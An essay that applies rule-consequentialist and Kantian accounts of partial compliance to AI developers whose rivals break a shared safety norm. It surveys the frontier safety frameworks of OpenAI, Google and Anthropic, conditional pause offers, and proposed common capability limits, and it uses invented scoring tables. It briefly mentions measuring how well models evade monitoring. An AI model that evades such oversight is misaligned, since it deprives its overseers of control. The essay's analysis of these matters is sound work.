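# Following safety rules that rivals break: rule-consequentialist and Kantian answers for AI developers

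## The problem of following rules that others break

Some moral rules do great good if nearly everyone follows them, but little good, or even harm, if many people do not. The philosopher Derek Parfit used pacifism as his example. If everyone followed the rule never to use violence, nobody would need defending. But some people are violent, and someone who follows the rule among them cannot protect herself or anyone weaker. Podgorski retells the example in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* to show that when a theory selects rules by imagining that everyone obeys them, it leaves out what happens when only some people do.

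Philosophers call this situation partial compliance, in which some of the people to whom a rule applies (noncompliers) do not follow it. Parfit named the resulting difficulty the ideal world objection. He later described it in *Responses* (2017) as the objection that a theory requires us to follow ideal rules even when we know that our acts will have very bad effects because other people are breaking those rules. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold 2024) lists rule consequentialism and one version of Kant's universal-law test among the theories for which it may be fatal.

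Adding an exception for when others break the rule does not solve the problem if we judge rules only by their consequences under full compliance, because we then cannot distinguish sensible exceptions from monstrous ones. Suppose the rule is "be a pacifist unless someone else is violent first, and then defend yourself and others". If everyone complies, nobody is violent first, so the exception never applies and the rule has exactly the same consequences as plain pacifism. The same is true of "be a pacifist unless someone else is violent first, and then kill as many people as you can", a variant that Parfit himself noticed.

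Keeping a rule that others break can also be pointless without being dangerous. Parfit discusses an example from Douglas Portmore in which preventing a climate disaster would require heavy sacrifices from nearly everyone, but nobody else is going to make them. A person who makes them anyway leaves herself and her family worse off without preventing the disaster.

Companies that build advanced AI systems may face a similar problem. A company can believe that every developer ought to follow some safety rule and know that certain rivals do not. Rule consequentialism and Kantian ethics both offer substantial guidance on whether the rivals' conduct changes what the company ought to do, but both have to deal with the ideal world objection.

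### Rule consequentialism

Act consequentialists judge each act by its consequences, and call it wrong if another available act would have done more good. Rule consequentialists judge whole codes of rules by their consequences, and call an act wrong if the best code forbids it, even when breaking the code would do more good.

Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* uses a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson that shows how rule consequentialism differs from act consequentialism. A small-town sheriff has no idea who committed a murder, and a lynch mob will hang five people unless he pins the crime on one person. If he can get away with it, framing that person means four fewer deaths, and act consequentialists struggle to explain why he should not. Rule consequentialists can point to the value of courts that people trust. This trust comes from the conduct of many officials,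 so one sheriff can neither create nor destroy it. Benefits of this sort are a large part of the theory's appeal, but they also explain why noncompliers give it so much trouble. Where general compliance has broken down, a person who still keeps the rule may bear the burden of doing so and get none of the benefit.

Brad Hooker, the best-known contemporary defender of rule consequentialism, sets out the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). He proposes that we find the code that would have the highest expected value if an overwhelming majority of each new generation came to accept it, and count as wrong all the acts it forbids and no others. (A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.) Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, calls this code the ideal code.

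Hooker refers to new generations so that the burden of unlearning bad rules does not count against better ones. Having raised everyone on sexist rules should not give a society a reason to keep them. He refers to an overwhelming majority because moral teaching never succeeds with everyone. If everyone had internalized the rules, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and have no use, so the ideal code would contain none. He suggests a figure of about 90 per cent, which other philosophers dispute. If a tenth of the population has not internalized the code, pacifism no longer looks like the best rule about violence, although Podgorski argues that the deeper fault remains.

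Earlier rule-consequentialists judged a code by what would happen if people complied with it, whereas Hooker judges it by what would happen if people accepted it. Complying with a rule means acting as it directs, while accepting it means internalising it, so that it becomes part of one's conscience. A person can do one without the other. A driver may keep to the speed limit only because of the cameras, and someone who sincerely believes in honesty may lie when frightened.

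Acceptance of a rule also has effects of its own. People feel safer when they know that their neighbours accept a rule against theft. Getting a rule accepted takes teaching, which is harder the more complicated or demanding the rule is. In Hooker's illustration, a simple code A would be worth *n* once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code B would be worth *n* + 5. But getting people to internalise the codes would take 1 from A's value and 7 from B's, so the simpler code is better overall, at *n* − 1 against *n* − 2.

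### Kant's formulas, and the part of morality that others may enforce

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) grounded duty in reason and held that whether an act is right depends on its maxim, not its results. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it states what she does, when, and for what end. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave several formulas for testing maxims and regarded them as versions of one law.

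Kant's formula of universal law permits a person to act only on a maxim that she could also will everyone to act on. The maxim of making lying promises whenever they benefit her fails this test, because if everyone thought such promises permissible, nobody would believe a promise. The formula of humanity requires her to treat rational beings, herself included, always as ends and never merely as means. The formula of the kingdom of ends requires her to act as if she were making laws for a community whose members are all ends in themselves and all make the laws they live under. Kant admitted that someone who lives by such laws cannot count on other people to do the same, but he held that the laws still bind her.

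In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) found the formula of humanity too vague to settle difficult questions about how to act. He thought the universal-law formula was more useful, at least for cases such as overfishing and pollution, in which each act does trivial or imperceptible harm to any one person but the acts together do great harm. A fisherman who considers only the effects of his own catch may see nothing wrong with it, but he can see what is wrong by asking whether he could will that everyone fish as he does.

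The same question raises the ideal world objection to Kant. Perl quotes Parfit's complaint in *On What Matters* (2011) that, when other people are behaving differently, Kant's formula can require acts that "would make things go very badly, and for no good reason". Kant notoriously accepted a similar result when he argued that it is wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer.

In another part of Kant's moral theory, however, other people's wrongdoing matters from the start. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he distinguished ethics from right (*Recht*). Right concerns people's outer freedom, or how one person's conduct limits what another can do, and others may enforce its duties, as when a court makes a debtor pay. Ethics also covers the ends people adopt and their reasons for acting, and nobody can force a person to adopt an end. So on Kant's account, anyone dealing with a noncomplier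 must ask both what she ought to do herself and what she or a public authority may compel the noncomplier to do.

### Five developers and one norm

Suppose five companies of similar strength are developing the most capable AI systems. None has enough money, computing power or talent to leave the others behind or make them stop. A safety norm forbids all five from training a system past a stated level of capability until they have tested specified safeguards. All five would endorse it as a general rule, since each would rather everyone followed it than nobody did, but some of them, say two, break it anyway. Breaking the norm gives a company a head start and raises the chance of an accident that would hurt people far outside the industry. The example doesn't specify the size of the head start or the added risk, and some of the arguments depend on how large they are.

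The developer facing the choice has followed the norm so far and has good evidence that its two rivals have not. For simplicity, the example treats a company as a single agent. In a real company, particular directors, executives and engineers would make the decision, and they are the people who would have to internalize a rule.

The developer can choose among three policies. *Holding back* means following the norm whatever the others do. *Matching rivals* means following it only while all the others do. *Holding back and responding* means following it and also taking lawful steps against those who break it, such as publishing the evidence, reporting them to a regulator or pressing for a law.

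As long as all five companies keep the norm, these policies produce the same conduct, because nobody trains past the level and nobody has a breach to respond to. A theory that compared them only under full compliance would rank them equal, as it did with pacifism and its murderous variant. It would give the same rank to a policy of keeping the norm until somebody breaks it and then doing whatever one likes. Parfit saw that this is a bad result in general, because somebody has nearly always broken the ideal rules already, so a rule that allowed anything after a breach would permit the rest of us to do almost anything.

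The policies differ a little when we ask about the effects of accepting them. If each company knew that the others had adopted matching, it would have more to lose by breaching first, but also more reason to fear that a mistaken report of a breach would lead all of them to breach. Which effect would be larger is an empirical matter. Kant's test raises a similar difficulty, because its result depends on how the maxim is described. A developer could hardly will that all five act on the maxim "Train past the level whenever that gives me a lead", given the danger to itself. "Train past the level only if a rival already has" is harder to fault, since there might never be a first breach if everyone acted on it. Parfit, Hooker and Kant do not make these points about AI companies, though the points may follow from their theories together with the premises of the example.

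### What a breach can change

Partial compliance theory is the part of moral theory that takes noncompliance into account. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* distinguishes two kinds. Some theories address people who mean to comply when others will not, as just war theory does for a state under attack. Others design requirements for people who are all likely to fall short, as with the early pandemic restrictions. A developer that means to follow safety rules needs to know what to do when rivals break them. Anyone drafting a safety norm for the whole industry must also consider how tempted each company will be to break it.

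A rival's breach might reduce the developer's obligations, leave them unchanged, or add new ones. A single wrong can have all three effects. For example, the victim of a violent attack may use force that was impermissible before the attack, but she still may not injure a bystander, and if she is strong enough, she may now have to protect the attacker's other victims. Matching rivals is defensible only if the breach releases the developer from the norm. Holding back fits the view that the obligation is unchanged. Holding back and also responding fits the view that the obligation remains and the breach creates a further duty to do something about the offender.

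If the best outcome has all five companies holding back, it doesn't follow that the next best has as many of them as possible holding back. Kugelberg and Stemplowska warn against this kind of inference with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures a pain but causes nausea worse than the pain, and pill B stops the nausea. It is best to take both, but if B runs out, taking A alone is worse than taking nothing. Restraint by three companies out of five may well be better than restraint by none, but this has to be shown separately.

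Much of the philosophical argument concerns a case that comes from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and on the shore stand ten adults, any one of whom could rescue them all. If everyone helps, each adult has one child to save. Nine adults walk away. On what Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the makes-no-difference view, it does not matter whether the nine left by choice or a fallen tree cut them off. The adult who remains must save all ten children, provided the cost to her is reasonable. The principle is the same as before, though her burden may be ten times as great. On the fair share view, which Liam Murphy and David Miller have defended in different forms, morality does not ask compliers to absorb costs that noncompliers ought to have borne, so she has done her part once she has saved one. (Neither of them would in fact leave nine children to drown. Murphy allows that his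 principle may not cover some emergencies, and Miller appeals to humanitarian obligations.)

Kugelberg and Stemplowska find the fair share view hard to sustain. Murphy has to fix everyone's share at some moment, but no moment is the obvious choice if the adults arrive twenty seconds apart. And if one adult pulls out all ten children before the others act, the other nine have nothing left to do, so a person's duty already depends on what other people have done. If it can shrink when they do more, it is hard to see why it should never grow when they do less.

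The two sides disagree only about whether the remaining adult must do more than her share. Neither holds that she may leave because nine others did. So if keeping the safety norm were like a duty of rescue, neither view would support a developer matching its rivals. Keeping the norm is probably closer to a duty not to harm, since a company that trains past the level puts people at risk by its own act. On Murphy's account, duties of that kind bind each person separately.

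A better argument for matching starts from a variant of the pond case that Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention but set aside, in which saving even one child takes all ten adults. The one adult who stays can then save nobody. The developer's restraint could be equally useless if a single reckless company is enough to cause the disaster. But if each company that breaks the norm adds to the danger, the developer is more like an adult who can still save some of the children.

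## What AI developers say they will do if rivals are less careful

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework listing the dangerous capabilities they look for in their most advanced models and the safeguards they plan to apply to models that have them. Each company's framework makes some allowance for what other developers do. These companies have made many commitments with different conditions, unlike the five developers in the example, who faced a single norm. A company may therefore hold back in one respect and match its rivals in another. The frameworks also cover releasing a model, or using it inside the company, at least as much as training it.

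### Relaxing safeguards when a rival has few

OpenAI added the most explicit clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. To make such an adjustment, OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" first that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

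The clause lets OpenAI match rivals only to a limited extent. One careless company is enough to release OpenAI from some of its requirements, but OpenAI must still be more careful than that company. The word "may" makes this optional, so OpenAI could also keep its requirements unchanged. In the example, two rivals train past the agreed level without testing their safeguards, and the clause would not apply until one of them released the result.

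OpenAI might meet the condition about overall risk if one careless company were already enough to cause a disaster, but not if each additional careless company increased the danger.

Google considers rivals' safeguards in its ordinary decisions about whether a model is safe enough, and has no separate procedure for responding to rivals who are less careful. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), the highest-numbered version that Google DeepMind lists, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. When a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, such as helping people make biological weapons, Google assesses whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what harm similar events have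 done. It also considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that if those models are about as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

Google makes a similar comparison for security, meaning the protection of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft or tampering. It recommends a security level for each critical capability level but may accept a different one as adequate, for example if that level equals or exceeds what others apply to comparable models. The security test covers further development as well as release, so it is closer to the example's norm, which is about training.

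Both provisions let Google match its rivals, although a rival's carelessness is only one factor in the decision. However, where the danger is that a model could automate AI research, Google's list of considerations for judging its deployment safeguards does not include what other companies' models can do, though the security comparison still applies.

At the start of the framework, Google also says more generally that the social value of certain safety measures "is significantly reduced if not broadly applied", and that its own adoption of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The first phrase suggests that one company's effort is worth less when others make none, and the second that it may be worth hardly anything. Google does not name the measures in this passage or say that it will drop them if others don't adopt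 them. A developer could agree with the remark and still adopt any of the three policies.

### Anthropic's retreat from acting alone

Anthropic used to promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The commitment survived several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still described it as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

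On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it has revised the new text four times since. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July and listed as current on a page Anthropic last updated on 2 December, separates what the company expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does" from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations by setting an example, doing technical research and pressing for them in public policy, but that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

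Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. Its old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same, but the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

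The two sets of standards differ most visibly for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model be able to argue convincingly that using or stealing it would not make even users backed by the most powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its critical AI development work, systematically check how its models behave, and publish risk reports with outside review. It expects to lead the industry but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Many of its plans are public goals, which it distinguishes from "hard commitments".

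A few promises depend explicitly on competitors. Those that could require Anthropic to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that Anthropic expects to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation described in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do | Closest policy |
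|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Holding back, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs | Matching rivals |
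| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to equal it, though not necessarily delay | Matching a rival's improvement |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | "Strongly consider pausing", with no promise to do so | Left open |

The five-developer example belongs in the last row because the companies are of similar strength and two have broken the norm. In that case, Anthropic would be free to hold back or continue. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

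Anthropic has set itself requirements for continuing development when the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry. If it defends its decision partly by pointing to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with its competitors', the benefits it sees in continuing, and the steps it has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that shares in overseeing the company) must approve the risk report. A developer that followed this procedure would be responding to the problem while continuing development, a combination that none of the three policies covers.

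### Limits that every developer would share

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as people became more confident in safety techniques and as human capabilities grew. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

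In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) summarised a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made earlier that month. Under the proposal, each company could adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss, often expressed as "perplexity", measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of writing.

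The proposal has much the same form as the safety norm in the example, but it is ambiguous between two of the policies. Kaplan's summary has the companies using the measure "individually", which sounds like holding back, since each could commit without waiting for the rest. But the limits are also supposed to be shared, and a company might reasonably take that to mean its promise lapses if others refuse to join or later break theirs.

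Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his own company's loss figures. He also saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, according to a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns from rewards for good performance. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Second, companies could change a model's loss by altering how they train or test it. Third, a cap on loss might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

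Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. A company could offer to share data under any of the three policies. Better measures would make it easier to tell whether a rival had crossed a limit, which would help developers that want to match their rivals as well as those that want to report them.

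### Offers to pause if others do

Anthropic has publicly described the conditions under which it would stop. In June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

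In the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* summarises Anthropic's position as an offer to pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a policy of matching rivals, with the added condition that their compliance be proven. Read strictly, though, "only if" rules out pausing alone without committing Anthropic to pause once its competitors have. OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before Anthropic's post, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately decide the rules. That leaves open what a company should do until they have.

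By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing for a slower pace, though not a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, giving outside evaluators access to the company much like an employee's, whatever other developers did. The other two were common limits among companies in democratic countries and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Both need other parties to take part, which Amodei saw as an advantage because companies could then take more time over safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to shift if developers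 coordinated on pace, which implies that it is not yet acting as it would under coordination.

Some of the leaders' statements do not mention rivals' conduct as a condition. In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also said he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Read literally, both are promises to hold back whatever anyone else does. They would take effect if the company itself judged that it could not build such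 a system safely or keep people in control of it.

Anthropic has also held back in smaller ways without waiting for others. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei called this delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei describes this waiting period as an experiment, so Anthropic could end it if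 no rival followed.

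## How many people should a rule be assumed to reach?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make some of their safety promises depend on how rivals actually behave. Rule consequentialists instead judge each code of rules by imagining that a certain share of people accept it, and they tell everyone to follow the best code even if far fewer people actually accept it. The imagined share is called the acceptance rate, and which rate they choose can determine whether an act is wrong.

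Hooker recognised that an ideal code assumed to reach 100 per cent of people would have no rules for dealing with wrongdoers. Although 100 per cent is the obvious choice, because moral rules apply to everyone, such a code could not guide a developer whose rivals had already broken the safety norm.

Any figure below 100 per cent needs a justification. Hooker followed an earlier rule consequentialist, Richard Brandt, in choosing 90 per cent. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (Hooker and Fletcher 2008) repeats Hooker's reasons, which are that the rate should be close enough to 100 per cent to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but far enough below it that the problems caused by noncompliers do not look incidental. (Rule utilitarians are rule consequentialists who count only well-being as good, a difference that doesn't matter here.) The philosopher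 Michael Ridge objected that 89 or 91 per cent would do just as well, and that nothing so important should depend on an arbitrary number.

Hooker and Fletcher concede that their reasons do not single out 90 per cent, but they think this hardly matters if the rules it selects have no implausible implications. Ridge thought a code designed for 90 per cent acceptance would implausibly forbid people from urging good rules on others. Doing so seems arrogant when 90 per cent already accept the rules, but it may be a duty when only 60 per cent do.

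Hooker and Fletcher reply that the 90 per cent code already covers the second society. The code contains a general rule to do good for others, up to some limit of self-sacrifice. Within that limit, the rule requires a person to try to change her neighbours' morals if doing so would benefit others and she could do nothing better with her time. They add that some rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, seem to bind us whatever anyone else accepts, so Ridge's objection does not apply to them.

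Their reply shows that a rule can suit low acceptance without mentioning the acceptance rate. For instance, a policy of holding back and responding requires little beyond restraint when nobody breaks the safety norm, but much more when many companies do.

### Six ways to select a code

Let *V*(*c*, *r*) be the expected value of code *c* when a share *r* of people accept it, minus the burden of teaching it. Under each theory, we should choose the code with the highest score, but the formula for the score differs between theories.

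Under Hooker's fixed rate, a code's score is *V*(*c*, 0.9), its value at 90 per cent acceptance. The rate is arbitrary, and the score ignores how the code does at every other rate. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, imagines a world in which poverty would end if 90 per cent of people accepted a duty to give to charity. In fact fewer accept it, and the people who run the charities are so resentful that they do more harm than good with what they receive. The fixed-rate theory still requires people to give. The example can be adapted to any other fixed rate. Podgorski concludes more generally that no rate works, because all these theories judge rules by worlds that nobody can bring about.

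Teemu Toppinen defends judging a code by its value if everyone accepts it, *V*(*c*, 1). A rate of 100 per cent is less arbitrary than 90 per cent, but Kevin Tobia points out in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* that this approach still relies on a single rate, which is unlikely to occur.

Ridge's own proposal, the variable rate, averages *V*(*c*, *r*) over every rate from 0 to 100 per cent, or 101 values in whole percentages. Hooker and Fletcher object that a single outlier can distort the average. In their example, code A is worth 100 at each of three sample rates, while code B is worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at each of the other two. B has the higher average, 101 against 100, though it is worse at two of the three rates. They also object that comparing just three codes would take over 300 calculations.

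Ridge expected the best code to contain conditional rules, such as one for when most people accept the code and another for when hardly anyone does. Hooker and Fletcher think such rules could become intolerably demanding. If hardly anyone accepted a duty to help strangers, the few who did might have to make enormous sacrifices.

Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, questions testing a code at every acceptance rate, since people will in fact accept it at only one. She imagines one generation deciding which code to teach the next. The teachers can influence how many people accept a code, for example by using harsher methods, but any harm from those methods counts against the code. As acceptance rises, the results usually improve until the burden of winning over the remaining holdouts outweighs the benefit. The teachers should therefore compare each code at the rate where it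 does best, its optimum rate. A code's score is then the largest value that *V*(*c*, *r*) takes at any *r*. In Smith's graph, a code that peaks at about 75 per cent acceptance scores higher than one that peaks at about 80 per cent, although the second is better at 100 per cent.

However, a code may be very unlikely to reach the acceptance rate at which it works best. In *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, Tobia describes a code that does slightly better than the alternatives, but only when between about 55 and 65 per cent of people accept it. A safer code does better at nearly every other rate. Smith's teachers can at least aim for the rate they want, since they choose how to bring up everyone else. No AI company has that kind of influence over the people who run its competitors.

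Tobia objects that a plain average treats every rate as equally likely, so 4 per cent acceptance counts as much as 98 per cent even when we know that one is far more probable. He therefore weights each rate by its probability. If *p*(*c*, *r*) is the probability that a share *r* of people would accept code *c* if society adopted it, the code's score is the sum of *p*(*c*, *r*) × *V*(*c*, *r*) over all rates. The main worry is that nobody could do the calculation. Tobia answers that expected values are designed for people who lack full information, and that a society can divide up the work and revise its estimates as it learns more.

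All five theories specify in advance which rates to consider. Timothy Miller's *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem* (2015) proposes calculating the rates instead, and lets them differ from rule to rule. Miller pairs each code *c* with a method *m* of teaching and enforcing it, works out how many people would then accept and comply with its rules, and picks the code in the pair with the highest value, *V*(*c*, *m*).

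Tobia has two replies. First, even with the method settled, we can't be certain how many people would accept the code, so we still have to decide whether *V*(*c*, *m*) should be a best case, an average or something else. Second, a theorist can't stipulate the method, because politics and social custom affect how any society teaches and enforces its morals. Tobia gives an example with four codes and four methods, in which an attempt to use one method might result in any of the four, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. One code has the highest unweighted average over the four methods, another the highest single value and a third the highest expected value.

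Miller's proposal still makes clear, as the others do not, that acceptance depends partly on enforcement. Developers might be much more willing to accept a safety norm backed by inspections than one that exists only in a voluntary pledge. Instead of fixing an acceptance rate, some recent rule consequentialists, including Miller, ask which code it would be best to teach to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as an advantage that they don't have to say exactly how many people would fail to learn the code. They do have to assume that the teaching works well enough to produce a good deal of cooperation and security.

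### The three policies at five acceptance rates

Invented scores for the developer's three possible policies can show how much the choice of acceptance rate matters. For now, the acceptance rate means the share of people running AI companies who accept the policy. The scores already include the burden of teaching each policy.

| Policy | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back | 5 | 15 | 40 | 75 | 100 |
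| Matching rivals | 20 | 22 | 25 | 30 | 85 |
| Holding back and responding | 12 | 30 | 55 | 80 | 94 |

Holding back does best when everyone accepts it, because it is the simplest policy to teach and nobody breaks the norm. It does very badly when only 25 per cent accept it, assuming that careful companies then fall behind and reckless ones take the lead. Responding takes more effort to teach, and that extra effort is largely wasted if everyone accepts the norm but is worthwhile if some do not.

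Matching scores poorly at every acceptance rate below 100 per cent because a single breach frees everyone who accepts the policy to break the norm, so hardly anyone keeps it. Even at 100 per cent, matching scores only 85, because a false report of a breach could set off real ones.

The next table applies the selection rules to these scores. It leaves out Miller's, which would need further assumptions about teaching and enforcement. For Tobia's weighted average, it uses two sets of probabilities for acceptance at 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and assigns zero probability to higher rates.

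| Selection rule | Holding back | Matching rivals | Holding back and responding | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, 90% | 75 | 30 | 80 | Holding back and responding |
| Top rate | 100 | 85 | 94 | Holding back |
| Variable rate (plain average) | 47 | 36.4 | 54.2 | Holding back and responding |
| Optimum rate | 100 | 85 | 94 | Holding back |
| Weighted average: 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 8.25 | 20.55 | 16.85 | Matching rivals |
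| Weighted average: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 15 | 21.6 | 26 | Holding back and responding |

So rule consequentialists who agreed on every score could still recommend any of the three policies. According to Podgorski, Parfit preferred rules that do best at any level of adherence. Read strictly, this test rules out all three policies, since none is best at all five rates. Tobia also mentions a cautious approach, which nobody had yet defended, of choosing the code whose worst result is least bad. That would favour matching, whose lowest score is 20, compared with 12 for responding and 5 for holding back.

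The five rates are bunched towards the top of the scale, so the plain average only approximates Ridge's. But if we draw straight lines between the scores and average evenly from 25 to 100 per cent, the results are about 36, 28 and 46, in the same order as before.

The two weighted averages give different results because they use different probabilities for very low acceptance. If 25 and 50 per cent were the only possible rates, matching would do better than responding exactly when 25 per cent was more likely. Some people will find this hard to accept as an account of right and wrong, because the more reckless we expect the industry to be, the stronger each company's case for joining in. Supporters of the top rate avoid that result, but only by ignoring how many companies are likely to reject the norm.

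Using the same probabilities for every policy is also a simplification, because in Tobia's formula they depend on the code. Companies might accept a policy of matching more readily than one that obliges them to report their competitors. If the more pessimistic probabilities (0.8, 0.15 and 0.05) apply to responding and the more hopeful ones to matching, matching scores higher, by 21.6 to 16.85.

The most contestable of the invented scores is the 20 for matching at 25 per cent acceptance. When three quarters of companies reject the norm, those that accept matching break it too, so the comparison with holding back in effect assumes that restraint by a quarter of companies is worse than restraint by none. That might be true if Anthropic is right about the dangers of pausing alone, but it is probably false if every additional company that breaks the norm makes a disaster more likely. A small change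 in this score would change the verdict. If matching scored 15 instead of 20, responding would win even with the pessimistic probabilities, by 16.85 to 16.55.

The scores at full acceptance are also open to doubt. The argument that nobody would need rules about wrongdoers assumes that everyone who accepts the norm also keeps it. But an executive who sincerely accepts the norm may still be tempted into breaking it when a competitor is about to release a better model. If that happened often enough, readiness to report breaches would be worthwhile even if everyone in the industry accepted the norm, and responding might score higher than holding back under the top and optimum rates too.

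### What the people who reject the code would do

A rule's score at any acceptance level below 100 per cent also depends on how the remaining people behave. Smith argues that none of the theories, her own included, specifies this, and that the omission is fatal. If 60 per cent of people accept a rule requiring them to repay their debts, the other 40 per cent might repay everything unless it would ruin them, pay late, or kill their creditors, and the rule's score would differ in each case.

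One solution would be to assume that people who don't accept the code behave in a certain way, for example that they all follow their own interests. Smith shows that the choice of assumption can change which code is best. She imagines two people, one who accepts the code and one who doesn't. Code 1 requires an act worth 100 to society, and code 2 requires an act worth 90 that is also in each person's own interest. Breaking the code carries penalties of 25 in social disapproval and 5 in guilt.

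If the person who rejects the code acts from self-interest, code 1 yields 100 + 90 − 30 = 160. Code 2 yields 90 + 90 − 5 = 175, because he does what the code requires for the wrong reason and feels only the guilt. If he instead follows the prevailing morality, and this leads him to an act worth 10, code 1 yields 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 and code 2 yields 90 + 10 − 30 = 70. Code 1 now ranks higher, and Smith sees no principled way to choose between the two assumptions.

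In a reply to Smith also titled *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Shang Long Yeo argues that we can estimate how likely each pattern of rejection is and take an expected value over all of them. Smith already does this for other kinds of uncertainty. Yeo also thinks Smith's argument would prove too much. Legislators don't know how many people who break a smoking ban will pay the fine and how many will go to jail, but nobody concludes that they can't evaluate the ban.

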